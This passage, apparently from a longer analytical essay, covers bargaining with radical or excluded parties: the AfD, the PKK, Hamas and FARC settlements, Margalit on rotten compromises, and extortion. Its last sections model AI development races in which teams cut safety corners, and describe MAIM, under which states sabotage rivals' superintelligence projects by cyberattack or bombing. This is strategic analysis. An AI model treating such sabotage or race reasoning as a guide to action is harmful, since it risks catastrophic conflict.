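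Germany doesn't fit this pattern very well. In January 2025 the Christian Democrats passed a motion to turn asylum seekers back at the border with votes from the Alternative for Germany (AfD), while still ruling out a coalition with it, a policy known as the firewall. In the federal election a month later, the AfD won 20.8 percent of the vote, twice its share in 2021. It might have done even better without the firewall, and one election isn't enough to tell. The firewall hadn't made the AfD more moderate, either. The party began in 2013 mainly as an opponent of the euro and became strongly anti-immigration while the other parties were refusing to govern with it. The arrival of large numbers of refugees from 2015 probably contributed more to this shift than ostracism did.

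Copying also makes moderation harder to measure, because if the mainstream moves towards a radical party, the gap between them shrinks even if the radical party hasn't moved. Hjermitslev cites research by Markus Wagner and Thomas Meyer showing that the average mainstream left party is now as far to the right on cultural questions as the average radical right party was in the 1980s. Akkerman, however, found almost no effect of the radical right on the mainstream left.

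### Which parties get admitted

Radical parties that are already becoming more moderate are more likely to be acceptable partners, so a simple comparison of admitted and excluded parties can make inclusion look more effective than it is. For example, five of ten radical parties might already be moderating, and mainstream parties might admit four of those five and only one of the others. Even if admission has no effect, 80 percent of the admitted parties will have moderated, compared with 20 percent of the excluded ones.

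Van Spanje and van der Brug assumed that the decision to ostracise a party depended on a country's political culture and not on the party's own attitudes. *Parties beyond the pale*, a later analysis of 31 anti-immigration parties, casts doubt on this. It found that other parties were more likely to ostracise a party if it was too small for them to need its support, and if they could argue that its ideology was unacceptable. Size may also affect moderation directly, since a large party has more voters who don't share its strongest views.

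The research on Islamists has the same weakness. Tezcür suggests that institutions mostly moderate people who have already given up radical ideas. Few of the groups in Schwedler's review had tried to overthrow a government by force, and foreign researchers tend to meet the more liberal leaders, usually in big cities.

Researchers can partly deal with this by following the same party for years before and after it joins the government. If the party was already moderating at the same rate before it joined, joining probably didn't cause the change. But the hope of joining may have, as seems to have happened in Austria, and a before-and-after comparison could miss this effect.

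A better design would compare parties whose seats were just enough to give a coalition a majority with similar parties that fell just short. A few thousand votes would then decide which parties entered government, and those votes would have little to do with whether a party was already moderating. Close national cases are hard to find, because radical right parties have seldom been in government. They would also provide little evidence about a party that others would keep out of government even if it held the deciding seats. Researchers could also compare branches of one party in towns where it joined the local government with branches in towns where other parties kept it out, ideally after similarly close results.

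## Shares granted in return for limits on harm

Radical parties do not reliably change their aims when they are admitted to government or when they are shut out, so a settlement may have to work even if their aims stay the same. *Conditional inclusion* means giving such a party a share in return for accepting limits on harm, and taking the share back if the party breaks those limits. A rebel movement might hold ministries as long as it keeps no army, or a strict religious sect might run its own valley as long as it lets people leave.

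Such a bargain has five parts: what the party gets, what it must not do, who checks compliance, what it loses if it cheats, and which side moves first. Armed groups in Turkey and Gaza had agreed to disarm but had not verifiably done so by late 2026, and much of the difficulty was over who would check compliance and who would move first.

### What a cheat stands to lose

Suppose a party receives a share worth 0.1 every year and values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's. All its future shares, starting next year, are then worth 0.9 to it today. If it cheats, it has a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing them all. Its expected loss is therefore 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9), so it will comply if cheating would gain it less than that. More generally, a party complies if its gain from cheating is less than the chance of detection times the value of the shares it would lose.

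Guaranteed detection would raise the limit to 0.9. Doubling the share would do the same, so better inspection can spare the other parties from granting a much larger share. But the party might gain far more than 0.9 by seizing the capital. The threat of forfeiture works best against smaller violations, so a settlement also needs some way to make the largest ones difficult.

A share that nobody can take back does not deter the party from causing harm, because the party keeps it whatever it does. The grantor therefore has to build any limits into the share before granting it. For example, a state that cedes land permanently can demolish the forts first, or keep the fortified ridge and cede the farmland below it.

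If the others can take back a party's share, the party may doubt that it will keep the share even if it respects the agreed limits. This is why the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model want the vote instead of payments. Conditional inclusion deliberately makes a share easy to cancel, so the party has to believe that the others will cancel it only if it cheats.

Suppose a party that complies still has a 20 percent chance each year of losing its share permanently, because the government may falsely accuse it, deliberately or by mistake. Its future shares are worth only about 0.32 to it. Cheating raises the chance of losing them from 20 percent to 50 percent, so the party will resist cheating only if the gain is below about 0.10, compared with 0.45 when it could trust the checker. A government that wants the limits to hold therefore has a reason to let someone else judge whether the party has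 broken them.

### Who disarms first

Northern Ireland's main paramilitary groups stopped fighting in 1994, but more than a year later all-party talks had not begun. Some parties insisted that the paramilitaries hand over some weapons before the talks. The parties close to the paramilitaries replied that nobody had mentioned this condition before the ceasefires, and that there would have been no ceasefires if anyone had.

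The British and Irish governments asked a panel chaired by the former US senator George Mitchell for advice. The panel, the International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), concluded that January that no paramilitary group would disarm before talks, and suggested that some disarmament take place during them. If each side takes small steps in turn, neither risks much at any one step.

The panel also recommended that everyone at the talks accept six commitments, now known as the Mitchell Principles. The parties were to use only peaceful and democratic means, support the total disarmament of all paramilitaries, let an independent commission verify it, and oppose any use of force to influence the negotiations. They were also to abide by whatever agreement resulted, try to change it only peacefully, and help end "punishment" killings and beatings.

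Other recommendations made it easier for the paramilitaries to comply. They could destroy their own weapons as long as the commission verified it. The authorities would not run forensic tests on the weapons or prosecute people for possessing them, and nothing in the procedure should look like a surrender.

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) ended its ceasefire within weeks, and when talks opened that June, the governments excluded Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA. The IRA declared a new ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Féin then accepted the principles and joined the talks that September. In February 1998 the governments suspended the party for a few weeks after the police blamed the IRA for two killings. Suspension let the governments penalise Sinn Féin without ending the process, and the party returned in time for the agreement of April 1998.

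The principles governed only admission to the talks, but the 1998 agreement added a share in government by entitling the larger parties to ministries in proportion to their seats. Disarmament was much slower than the panel had hoped. Britain suspended the new government in 2000 because the IRA had not begun to disarm, and the IRA did not finish until 2005. Still, if the governments had required disarmament before talks, there might have been no agreement.

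Turkey is requiring the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to disarm and disband before it applies a law on what happens to the group's members. The PKK began fighting the Turkish state in 1984, in a conflict that has killed more than 40,000 people, and announced in May 2025 that it would disarm and disband. The law came into force in August 2026, but according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026), it has no effect until Turkey's security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist and surrendered all its weapons, and the National Security Council confirms their finding.

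After that, the state will defer prosecutions of eligible members for five or ten years, depending on the seriousness of the offence. It will drop the cases if nobody commits a terrorist offence during that time, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Законопроект за реинтеграция в обществото на Кюрдската работническа партия* explains. This is a sensible forfeit because each former fighter has something to lose for years after disarming.

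The leaders who must complete the disarmament gain much less. Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) reported that the law excludes the PKK's jailed founder, Abdullah Öcalan, and other senior figures. The law also does not address wider Kurdish demands for political and cultural rights.

The Turkish state itself verifies whether the PKK has disarmed. Its National Security Council met in late November 2026 without finding that the PKK had done so, and Bianet's *MGK "teyit, tespit" yapmadı, bildiri her zamanki gibi* points out that the law gives the council no deadline. The PKK had emptied four camps in northern Iraq by 8 October. But Aydemir's *Silah bırakma sürecinde kritik eşik* reports that there is no published inventory of surrendered weapons that independent observers could check. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the PKK is holding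 weapons back or the government is withholding a confirmation that the PKK has earned.

The government does have its own reason to finish the process. President Erdoğan has reached his two-term limit but could run again if parliament called an early election. He may want the votes of the main pro-Kurdish party to call one.

### Limits on methods and limits on aims

The Mitchell Principles restricted Sinn Féin's methods but left it free to campaign for a united Ireland. The Quartet (the United Nations, the United States, the European Union and Russia) asked for more from Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, after it won the parliamentary election of January 2006. The Quartet called for every member of the new government to be committed to non-violence, recognition of Israel, and acceptance of previous agreements. In March it noted that the government had not made these commitments, and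 repeated that donors would review their aid in light of them.

The demand for non-violence limited Hamas's methods, but the demand to recognise Israel required it to give up one of its central aims before negotiations had started. The demand to accept previous agreements is easier to defend. Those agreements had created the Palestinian Authority, the government Hamas was about to run, and a party that rejects them is in a weak position to claim powers under them.

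The Quartet also had little to take away, because Hamas had won its offices from Palestinian voters and outsiders could withhold only money and diplomatic contact. Hamas did not accept the Quartet's conditions, Western donors stopped direct aid to its government, and in June 2007 Hamas seized Gaza by force from the rival Fatah movement. Hamas might have accepted a narrower condition, such as a lasting ceasefire, but it had other backers and might have used the ceasefire to arm.

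The plan for Gaza after the war of 2023–25 offers Hamas no place in government. On 30 July 2026 President Trump announced an agreement for Hamas's complete disarmament. Under the terms described in Ynet's *Trump says Board of Peace reached deal for Hamas’ complete disarmament* (2026), Hamas and other armed groups would surrender their weapons in phases while Israeli forces withdrew. Hamas would give its weapons, tunnels and production sites to a monitored committee, according to Eichner and Halabi (2026), in *Gaza deal explained*.

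In early December, Hamas was still armed. It had accepted the plan, but Israel had officially rejected it. The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza ‘turning point’* reported that Israel had just agreed to let international peacekeepers into Gaza but was still keeping out the Palestinian committee that was supposed to receive the weapons.

Officials on the Board of Peace, the American-backed body that oversees the ceasefire, gave different accounts of the order in which Israel would withdraw and Hamas would disarm. JNS's *Blair* covers an interview in which Tony Blair, the former British prime minister and a board member, described the aim as Israel withdrawing "as they disarm". In the same month, another board official told the journalist Lazar Berman that withdrawal and reconstruction would begin only once Gaza was fully demilitarised (Berman, *BoP official*). A Hamas leader who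 believed the second official would expect to give up every weapon before seeing any withdrawal.

According to The Times of Israel's analysis, Hamas has little reason to disarm because it expects to outlast the process and does not think its survival is in danger. The compliance rule supports the same conclusion. Reconstruction would help the people of Gaza, but Hamas would have no share of its own to forfeit, so only the threat of attack is left to deter it. Israel has continued to kill Hamas commanders during the ceasefire, which weakens that threat if Hamas expects the killings to go on whether or not it disarms. The board's envoy asked Israel to stop the killings to test whether Hamas would disarm.

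None of this shows that offering Hamas ministries would work. In late November its leader Khalil al-Hayya promised to continue "the project of jihad to liberate our land and holy sites". A party with that aim might well use a share to prepare for another war, and Israel has little reason to trust a promise not to.

### Rebels who stand for election

Colombia's 2016 peace agreement guaranteed seats in Congress to the party formed by former members of the FARC, the country's largest rebel movement. The party received five seats in the Senate and five in the House for two terms, from 2018 to 2026, however badly it did at the polls. In return, as El Colombiano's *Partido Comunes desaparece* explains, its members agreed not to go back to war. UNITA lacked this kind of guarantee in Angola.

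NTN24's *Víctimas de secuestro de las Farc piden ser reconocidas con curules* reported that the party of the former FARC guerrillas missed the 3 percent of the vote it needed to keep its registration in the March 2026 election, the first in which it had no guaranteed seats. The electoral authority withdrew the party's legal status in a resolution of 23 September, and El Colombiano's *Oficial* reported in October that the decision was final.

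A share with an end date deters less as that date approaches. If the yearly share of 0.1 lasts only eight years, the party will forgo gains of up to about 0.23 in the first year, but in the eighth it has no future shares to lose. Colombia did not rely only on the seats. The FARC handed its weapons to a UN mission in 2017, and former members who return to war can lose the lenient sentences that a special court offers them. It is too early to know whether the loss of the party will matter.

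The seats didn't keep everyone in the agreement either. Some FARC units had refused to join it, and in 2019 the movement's former chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, announced that he was taking up arms again. Many victims resented the arrangement. Ingrid Betancourt, whom the FARC held hostage for more than six years, complained that the party had received free seats and five billion pesos a year, while victims who wanted to enter politics got no such help.

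Aila Matanock finds in *External Engagement* that no civil war settlement provided for rebels to compete in elections until the end of the Cold War, and that almost half have done so since. In her data on 122 peace agreements, these provisions are associated with an 80 percent increase in the chance of a lasting peace. If 40 in every 100 settlements would last without them, an increase of that size would mean about 72 lasting with them.

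Matanock attributes much of this to outsiders. Elections take place in public on known dates, so foreign observers can see whether each side is keeping its promises, and donors can withhold aid from whichever side isn't. Because the government can lose aid too, the former rebels have some protection against a false accusation or a broken promise.

The 80 percent figure may overstate the effect of elections. Foreign governments may choose to get involved where peace already looks likely, and rebels who expect to win votes may be more willing both to ask for elections and to stop fighting. There could also be a bias toward understating the effect, since Matanock finds that these provisions have helped end some of the longest and deadliest wars.

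### How terrorist groups end

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) covers a wider set of armed groups, many of them far smaller than a rebel army. Its data, compiled at the RAND Corporation, include 648 terrorist groups that existed between 1968 and 2006, of which 268 ended during that period.

| How the group ended | Share of the 268 |
|---|---|
| Joined the political process | 43% |
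| Police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 40% |
| Achieved victory | 10% |
| Military force | 7% |

Politics ended about 115 of the 648 terrorist groups, or 18 percent, though people sometimes cite the 43 percent figure as if it applied to all of them.

The table also can't show which method works best, because it doesn't record how often governments tried each one. The table would look the same if they had offered 400 groups a way into politics and relied on policing against 150, but politics would then have succeeded 29 percent of the time and policing 71 percent. The methods can also work together, since a group whose leaders are being arrested has more reason to negotiate. Groups that joined the political process didn't necessarily receive a guaranteed share, and some may have given up violence because they thought they could win votes.

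According to RAND's *U.S. Should Rethink* (2008), groups with narrow goals were more likely to reach a political solution than groups with a sweeping agenda like al-Qaeda's. This makes sense if governments can satisfy a narrow goal without giving up much, though some narrow goals still require harming people.

### Shares that harm nobody

In a hypothetical case, two value holders can each expect 0.2 from a fight, like the excluded party in the original bargaining example. The first is a religious community that wants land where it can live by its own strict rules. The second wants other people to suffer, and wants land where it can keep its victims. The dominant party offers each a harmless share, meaning land that the recipient may use for anything except hurting people or holding them against their will.

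The community loses a little by accepting, because some members will leave when they are free to go. If it values restricted land at 95 percent of the value of unrestricted land, a share of about 0.21 is enough to keep the peace.

The second value holder gets nothing it wants, however large the share. Land without victims is worth zero to it, so it prefers a fight worth 0.2 to a harmless share of the entire prize. Suppose it signs anyway, perhaps to gain time. The future shares it would forfeit by cheating are also worth zero, so by the compliance rule it will cheat as soon as it has anything to gain. (Stedman's total spoiler turns down a share for a different reason, which is that it wants all the power.)

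Most real parties with cruel aims presumably also want other things, such as safety, comfort or status. If a party values harmless land half as much as unrestricted land, it needs a share of 0.4 to keep the peace, which is the most that the dominant party in the original example would give up. The dominant party should be willing to give up more if the other party's victory would be a disaster for everyone else. In the version where each unit that party controls also does one unit of harm, fighting is worth only 0.3 to the dominant party, so it would give up as much as 0.7 in harmless land. That is enough for any party that values harmless land at 29 percent or more of the value of unrestricted land.

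The parties may also disagree about what is harmless. Tomasik's deep ecologists would regard a protected forest as an ideal share with no victims, but the animal welfarists would see millions of victims in it. To reach a settlement, they have to agree on whose suffering counts, and each side will probably find part of the other's answer unacceptable.

Opponents of slavery could offer Farmer Joe shirts because he also wanted shirts. A value holder that wants only suffering has no other aim to bargain over, so the other parties can defeat it, contain it or give it victims.

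## Refusing to deal on principle

Most people would refuse to hand over victims to a party that wants only suffering, even if that were the least damaging way to keep the peace. *Principled exclusion* extends this refusal to other cases, denying a party any share because of what it values or has done, whatever the consequences. Its defenders already accept that they may have to fight, so pointing out the damage a war would do doesn't answer them.

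People who refuse to deal on principle argue that the other party would use any share to do serious wrong. They add that whoever agrees to the share becomes partly responsible for that wrong, and that no saving in lives or money can make up for this. They also have to believe that people who refuse, and then get a war, bear much less responsibility for what the enemy does in it, because otherwise refusing would leave them no less guilty than agreeing.

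Each step is open to doubt. A party with cruel aims may accept a share it can't use to hurt anyone, as long as it also wants other things. Responsibility comes in degrees. A state that leaves its neighbour alone is less responsible for the neighbour's prisons than one that sends escaped prisoners back to them. A government that chooses war over a bad treaty also decides the fate of people who had no say, including its own conscripts and anyone the enemy captures.

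### Rotten compromises

The philosopher Avishai Margalit (2005), in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, defends a narrow version of the refusal. He thinks peace can outweigh the pursuit of justice, so it may be right to sign an unjust settlement. But he argues that people must not sign a *rotten compromise*, an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order of systematic cruelty and humiliation. By humiliation he means treating human beings as nonhuman. He singles out these two wrongs because he thinks morality rests on our shared humanity, which such an order denies.

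Margalit would allow an exception even to this ban if a rotten compromise were the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation. Saving money or territory wouldn't justify one, and on a strict reading neither would saving soldiers from ordinary deaths in battle.

He tests the idea on the United States Constitution, which protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand over slaves who had escaped from other states. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called the compact between North and South "a covenant with death and an agreement with hell". James Madison, one of the framers, disliked giving the slave trade another twenty years, but he compared the deal with the disagreement point, as a bargaining theorist would, and pointed out that the existing arrangement allowed the trade forever.

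In addition to this comparison, Margalit requires that the framers believed in good faith that the union would help end slavery within about a generation, because in his view nobody may sacrifice the people alive now for the freedom of their descendants. Although slavery lasted until 1865, he thinks the union probably did more to undermine it than to maintain it, but that the twenty-year clause stretched his rule to its limit.

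The generation rule can forbid a deal that helps the victims. Suppose slavery would have lasted a hundred years without the union and 78 years with it. Refusing to sign would have kept people enslaved for another 22 years, yet the rule would allow signing only if those years counted as "much worse" cruelty.

Margalit also considers Munich rotten, but his reason is that Hitler, who signed it, led a movement that rejected the idea of a shared humanity, and that this should have been clear by 1938. If Walther Rathenau, a statesman of the democratic Weimar Republic, had asked for the Sudetenland on behalf of its three million Germans, Margalit thinks his argument would have been a moral one, though flawed, since Czechoslovakia would still have lost its defences. Margalit does not blame Chamberlain's motive, which was a sincere wish for peace, or treat misjudging Hitler's reliability as a sin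 in itself.

But replacing Hitler with Rathenau also changes how the people living in the Sudetenland were likely to be treated. The agreement put Jews and German opponents of the Nazis there under Nazi rule. Rathenau, who was Jewish himself, would hardly have persecuted them. That difference seems enough to explain why giving the land to Hitler was so much worse than giving it to Rathenau would have been. A ban on any deal with a monstrous regime would also rule out harmless ones. Britain and Germany exchanged sick and wounded prisoners in 1943, and it's hard to see what was wrong with that.

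Another philosopher, Fabian Wendt, rejects the idea that rotten compromises need a special rule, arguing that the only moral limits on compromise are the ordinary limits on what people may do. If he is right, whether an agreement is acceptable depends on what each signatory agrees to do. If it is wrong for a state to return an escaped slave to his owner, it is also wrong to promise to do so, so the clause on escaped slaves was wrong whatever the states gained by agreeing to it. Leaving the slave trade alone for twenty years is easier to defend if the northern states had no means of stopping it, a difference that is lost when the whole Constitution is called rotten.

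### How repugnance affects the bargain

In the running example, extended beyond Fearon's model to include harm, a party's repugnant aims made a deal with it more attractive, although people who object to such aims often assume the opposite. When each unit in the party's hands caused one extra unit of harm, a deal was worth 0.6 to the dominant party and a fight only 0.3.

The more repugnant the party is, the greater the deal's advantage over fighting. If each unit the party controlled did ten units of harm, the deal would be worth −1.2 and the fight −2.4. In general, the deal's advantage is 0.1 × (2 + h), where h is the harm per unit. The party will settle for 0.2, but a war gives it 0.3 on average, because it might win everything. Anyone who wants it to control as little as possible should therefore prefer the deal. This holds at any odds that leave the party willing to fight, since it will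 always settle for slightly less than its chance of winning.

Refusing is better for the dominant party only if the act of agreeing causes a separate loss that doesn't depend on the size of the share. If each unit held does one unit of harm, that loss must exceed 0.3. For example, the dominant party should refuse if the deal would drive away a partner whose support is worth 0.35, and this reasoning doesn't require a theory of complicity.

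Complicity can also be modeled as a weight on the harm. Suppose the dominant party thinks harm it has agreed to is worse than the same harm done by an enemy that has beaten it. The deal is then worth 0.8 minus 0.2 times the weight, and the fight is still worth 0.3, so refusing is better if the weight exceeds 2.5. Some people would set the weight much higher. Garrison, who said his abolitionism admitted of no compromise, would presumably have refused to assign one.

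Even a weight of 2.5 is a lot to ask of the people who suffer the harm. Someone the party would imprison under either outcome has little reason to care whether a treaty permitted it. Potential victims care about how many of them the party will reach, and in this example that number is smaller under the deal.

### Extortion and its baseline

People may also refuse because a demand looks like extortion, as when Alice threatened to mistreat animals unless Bob gave her resources. To recognise extortion, the target needs a baseline, which is what the other party would have done if the target had been unable to comply.

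The party with a 30 percent chance of victory isn't extorting anyone when it asks for 0.2, because it could expect 0.2 from fighting even if nobody could pay it to stop. The two weaker groups in the earlier example about onlookers, by contrast, would each have lost by fighting, but could still demand payment because a war would also hurt the government. Such a group commits extortion if it threatens war just to collect the money.

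Margalit's test for coercion also depends on a baseline. He proposes that a threat coerces people if all the options it leaves them are noticeably worse than the ones they had before. He quotes Churchill's description of Munich as a robbery, in which Hitler demanded one pound at pistol point, then two pounds, and finally settled for £1 17s 6d and promises of goodwill. The robber has given up half a crown if the baseline is his second demand, but nothing if it is the position before he drew the pistol.

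The baseline describes what a party would do without an offer, which may be very different from what it has a right to do. In 1833 Britain's Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners for abolition. The owners kept slaves for profit and would have gone on doing so without the offer, so by this baseline they weren't extortionists. Many people would still say Britain paid them for something nobody can rightfully own.

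A party can also change its own baseline. If it expects others to make concessions in return for its restraint, it may build an army, or encourage hatred among its followers, until it really would attack if they refused. The fair baseline is then what it would have done if it had never expected to bargain, but its rivals can rarely observe that.

These problems could become much more serious if rivals with very different values were dividing the whole future. Forethought argues that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value, at least on some moral views. Suppose suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness produced with the same resources. If 99 percent of resources go to happy lives and 1 percent to executed threats, the total value is slightly below zero.

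Other views give a similar result for a different reason. Some limit how much good can count and, separately, how much bad can count. A large enough future could reach both limits, and if they were equal, the good and the bad would cancel out.

Threats could also do damage even if no one carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are willing. It concludes that preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort, even if that has downsides. But it admits that it hasn't studied the subject closely, and there is little public research, partly because researchers worry that discussing threats will encourage them.

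### Never paying

An obvious response is to refuse every extortionate demand and make sure everyone knows it. A threat that can't bring in money wastes effort, and carrying it out usually uses up resources too, so a rational extortionist will look for another target. The policy looks like principled exclusion from outside, but it is justified by its results, so its defenders have no reason to keep it if it doesn't deter threats.

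Suppose ten extortionists each demand 0.1 and threaten harm worth 0.5. Paying them all costs 1, and probably more in the long run, because they may come back. A target that never pays loses 0.5 to each extortionist who carries out the threat anyway, so refusing is better only if fewer than two of the ten do. If the threatened harm were 5, the target would lose five times as much from one executed threat as from paying everyone.

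Some extortionists do carry out their threats. They may enjoy the harm, want to frighten other targets, or not know about the target's policy of refusing. They may also have committed themselves in advance, just as the target has. If Alice has committed to mistreating animals unless Bob pays, and Bob has committed to never paying, the animals suffer and nobody gains. Each had a reason to commit first and announce it, but that works only if the other can still give way.

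The policy also requires the government to distinguish extortion from ordinary claims. If it treats every armed movement as a blackmailer, it will refuse to deal with some that would have fought anyway. In the running example, the government loses 0.2 from each such mistake, not counting any harm the movement does if it wins.

The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed a remedy called a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves neither side worse off however the bargaining goes. If each side leaves the bargaining to a representative whose behaviour it can't predict, the two sides can agree beforehand to replace the most destructive outcome with a milder one, while the representatives bargain exactly as they would have otherwise.

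In the running example, the sides could agree to draw lots at odds of 30 to 70 if talks fail. They would then get 0.3 and 0.7 on average, compared with 0.2 and 0.6 from a war. The representatives have to keep treating failure as if it meant war, or they will make fewer concessions because failure is less harmful. The loser of the draw also has to accept the result, the same difficulty Powell found with lotteries.

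A target of extortion can use a surrogate goal. Bob might instruct his representative to care as much about some worthless vases as about cruelty to animals. Alice could then threaten to smash the vases, and no animal would suffer if the representative refused to pay. She will agree to threaten the vases instead only if doing so is just as profitable, so the representative has to pay as often as it would have paid to protect the animals.

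A human negotiator would struggle to sincerely care about the vases. The arrangement may be more practical for an AI agent whose instructions Alice can inspect, if she trusts what she sees. Even then, Bob loses whatever his representative gives up. The arrangement fails completely if Alice wants the animals to suffer, because she then has no reason to accept vases instead.

### Fanatics and settlements

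A common argument for excluding fanatics, separate from concerns about complicity, is that no bargain with them can work. Fanatics are certain of their cause, hate those outside it, and will use almost any means to win. They may regard any trade as a betrayal of something sacred. Their aims can also require destroying the people they hate, as the Nazis' plans for the Jews did. If they believe that God or history guarantees victory, they will overestimate what they would gain from war and demand more than anyone else will give.

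Fanatics' threats may also be more credible than their promises. When a man says he will kill unbelievers, they have good reason to believe him, but much less reason to believe his promise to live beside them. This is a severe commitment problem. Hitler and Stalin were both able to make a deal, and they divided eastern Europe between them in August 1939, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union 22 months later.

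Refusing to bargain over something sacred is partly a way of bargaining. In 1977 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, told the Israeli parliament, "Our land does not yield itself to bargaining", and compared the nation's soil to the valley where God spoke to Moses. Margalit points out that such language can be a tactic, since a leader who has called land holy can't easily give it up, and the other side may therefore concede it. He also thinks it is dangerous, because the leader is stuck if it fails. Sadat never had to compromise over the soil, because Egypt got all of Sinai back under its 1979 peace treaty with Israel.

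Describing a dispute differently can help when neither side will give up its claim. In Margalit's example, Jews and Muslims who can't divide sovereignty over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem might agree to treat the dispute as one about how each may use the site. Dividing hours and entrances is fairly easy, but getting both sides to accept that they are arguing about use of the site is hard.

Several movements that their enemies considered beyond negotiation eventually settled. RENAMO and the IRA both disarmed, the IRA without giving up its aim of a united Ireland. These cases can't show how often fanatics settle, and RENAMO's leader may never have been one. But they are a reason to distrust the label "fanatic", because a government that doesn't want to make concessions has an obvious motive to say that its opponents would never accept any.

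A fanatical movement also contains people who joined out of fear, ambition or habit, and some of them may accept terms that its leaders reject. Even the Khmer Rouge split this way in 1996, when Ieng Sary, one of its most senior leaders, defected with several thousand fighters. The king pardoned him, and he and his followers kept control of Pailin, a district rich in gems and timber. The deal rewarded a man who had served in one of the twentieth century's most murderous governments, but it badly weakened what was left of the movement. In 2007 a court backed by the United Nations had him arrested despite the pardon. The arrest served justice, but it gave other commanders a reason to doubt any pardon they might be offered.

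## Racing for advanced AI when the loser gets nothing

Most of the excluded parties described so far fought, broke an agreement or put up with their position. A party can also rush to win before anyone can exclude it. Rushing is especially tempting when the first to build a new technology may gain control over everyone else, as some researchers expect with advanced AI. One side always wins in Tomasik's race between ecologists and animal welfarists, but both could lose a real race if the first to finish hurried so much that it built an AI it couldn't control.

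### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

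A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is the *enmity* between them. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer the disaster. A team that expects no share of a rival's success will have an enmity close to 1, unless it likes what the rival would do.

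If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams thinks it has one chance in n of winning. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. But its AI is more likely to fail in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, the team takes full precautions. For two teams with e and µ both at 1, the safety level is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. If e falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions.

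Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
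| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. But when enmity is lower, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that sees it is far ahead has no need to cut corners. The risk also falls as µ rises, because cutting corners then matters less than capability. If µ is large enough and teams know only their own capability, adding more teams makes the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

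The result on information is less comforting now than it was in 2013. Armstrong and colleagues could say then that AI researchers effectively didn't know their own capability because nobody knew how hard the problem was, but companies now publish their models' test scores.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether a faster and more open race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states don't know how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Both could be right, since openness might make a war less likely but, as in the race model, an accident more likely.

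### A share for the loser

An invented example shows how a guaranteed share could change a team's choice. A team slightly behind its rival has a 40 percent chance of winning if it is careful and 60 percent if it is hasty. A careful win leads to disaster 5 percent of the time, and a hasty win 30 percent. The rival is careful whatever the team does. If the winner takes everything, the team benefits only if it wins without causing a disaster. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 if it is hasty and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 if it is careful, so the team hurries, which raises the overall chance of disaster from 5 percent to 20 percent.

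Suppose the two sides agree that the loser will get 20 percent of whatever the winner gains. Care is then worth 0.418 to the team and haste 0.412, so the team does better by being careful. This holds whenever the loser's share is above about 17 percent. The rival gains most from the agreement. Its prospects improve from 0.38 to about 0.53, because the team is no longer risking the rival's future as well as its own.

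However, the team is slightly worse off than when it could race for everything (0.418 against 0.42). A loser's share of 17 percent is enough to keep it careful once it has signed, but it needs about 21 percent to want to sign. It also has to believe that the winner will hand over the share. If it expects to keep its own promise but thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the rival would do the same, being careful is better for it only if the loser's share is at least about 30 percent.

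Fear of disaster can sometimes make a team careful even if the loser is promised no share. If a hasty win ended in disaster half the time, haste would be worth only 0.30, and the team would choose to be careful. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly suggests that risks which threaten every competitor could create conditions for cooperation. But the competitors have to agree that the risks exist. Another model from RAND suggests that incentives will favour speed until states can use common knowledge of the dangers to coordinate.

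### Sabotage by states that fall behind

A state that expects to lose the race can try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference, then move on to open cyberattacks or bomb data centres. They would do this because they would be in danger whether the leader controlled such an AI or lost control of it.

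A lagging state that sabotages the leader's project is acting like Powell's declining party, which attacks while it still can. The ability to sabotage also gives the lagging state leverage in bargaining, because the leader can't finish the project safely without its consent.

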